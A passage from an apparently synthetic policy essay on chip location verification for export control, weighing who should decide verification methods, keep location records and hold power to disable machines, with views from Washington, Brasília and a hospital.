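Perfect data would not settle the remaining disputes. Even if pings never failed and cost nothing, someone would still have to decide whether Commerce or the exporter picks the method, who keeps the list of where every chip is, and whether a failed check should lead to an investigation or to the machine being disabled. A supporter in Washington may trust the US government with all of these powers, or at least more than the alternatives. The adviser in Brasília wants an international body to oversee the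 same chips, and the hospital would probably prefer that nobody outside the building could switch off the machines its ward uses. Foster's planned bill would make them argue directly about who should hold these powers, because it would make permission to use chips depend on the record of where they are.
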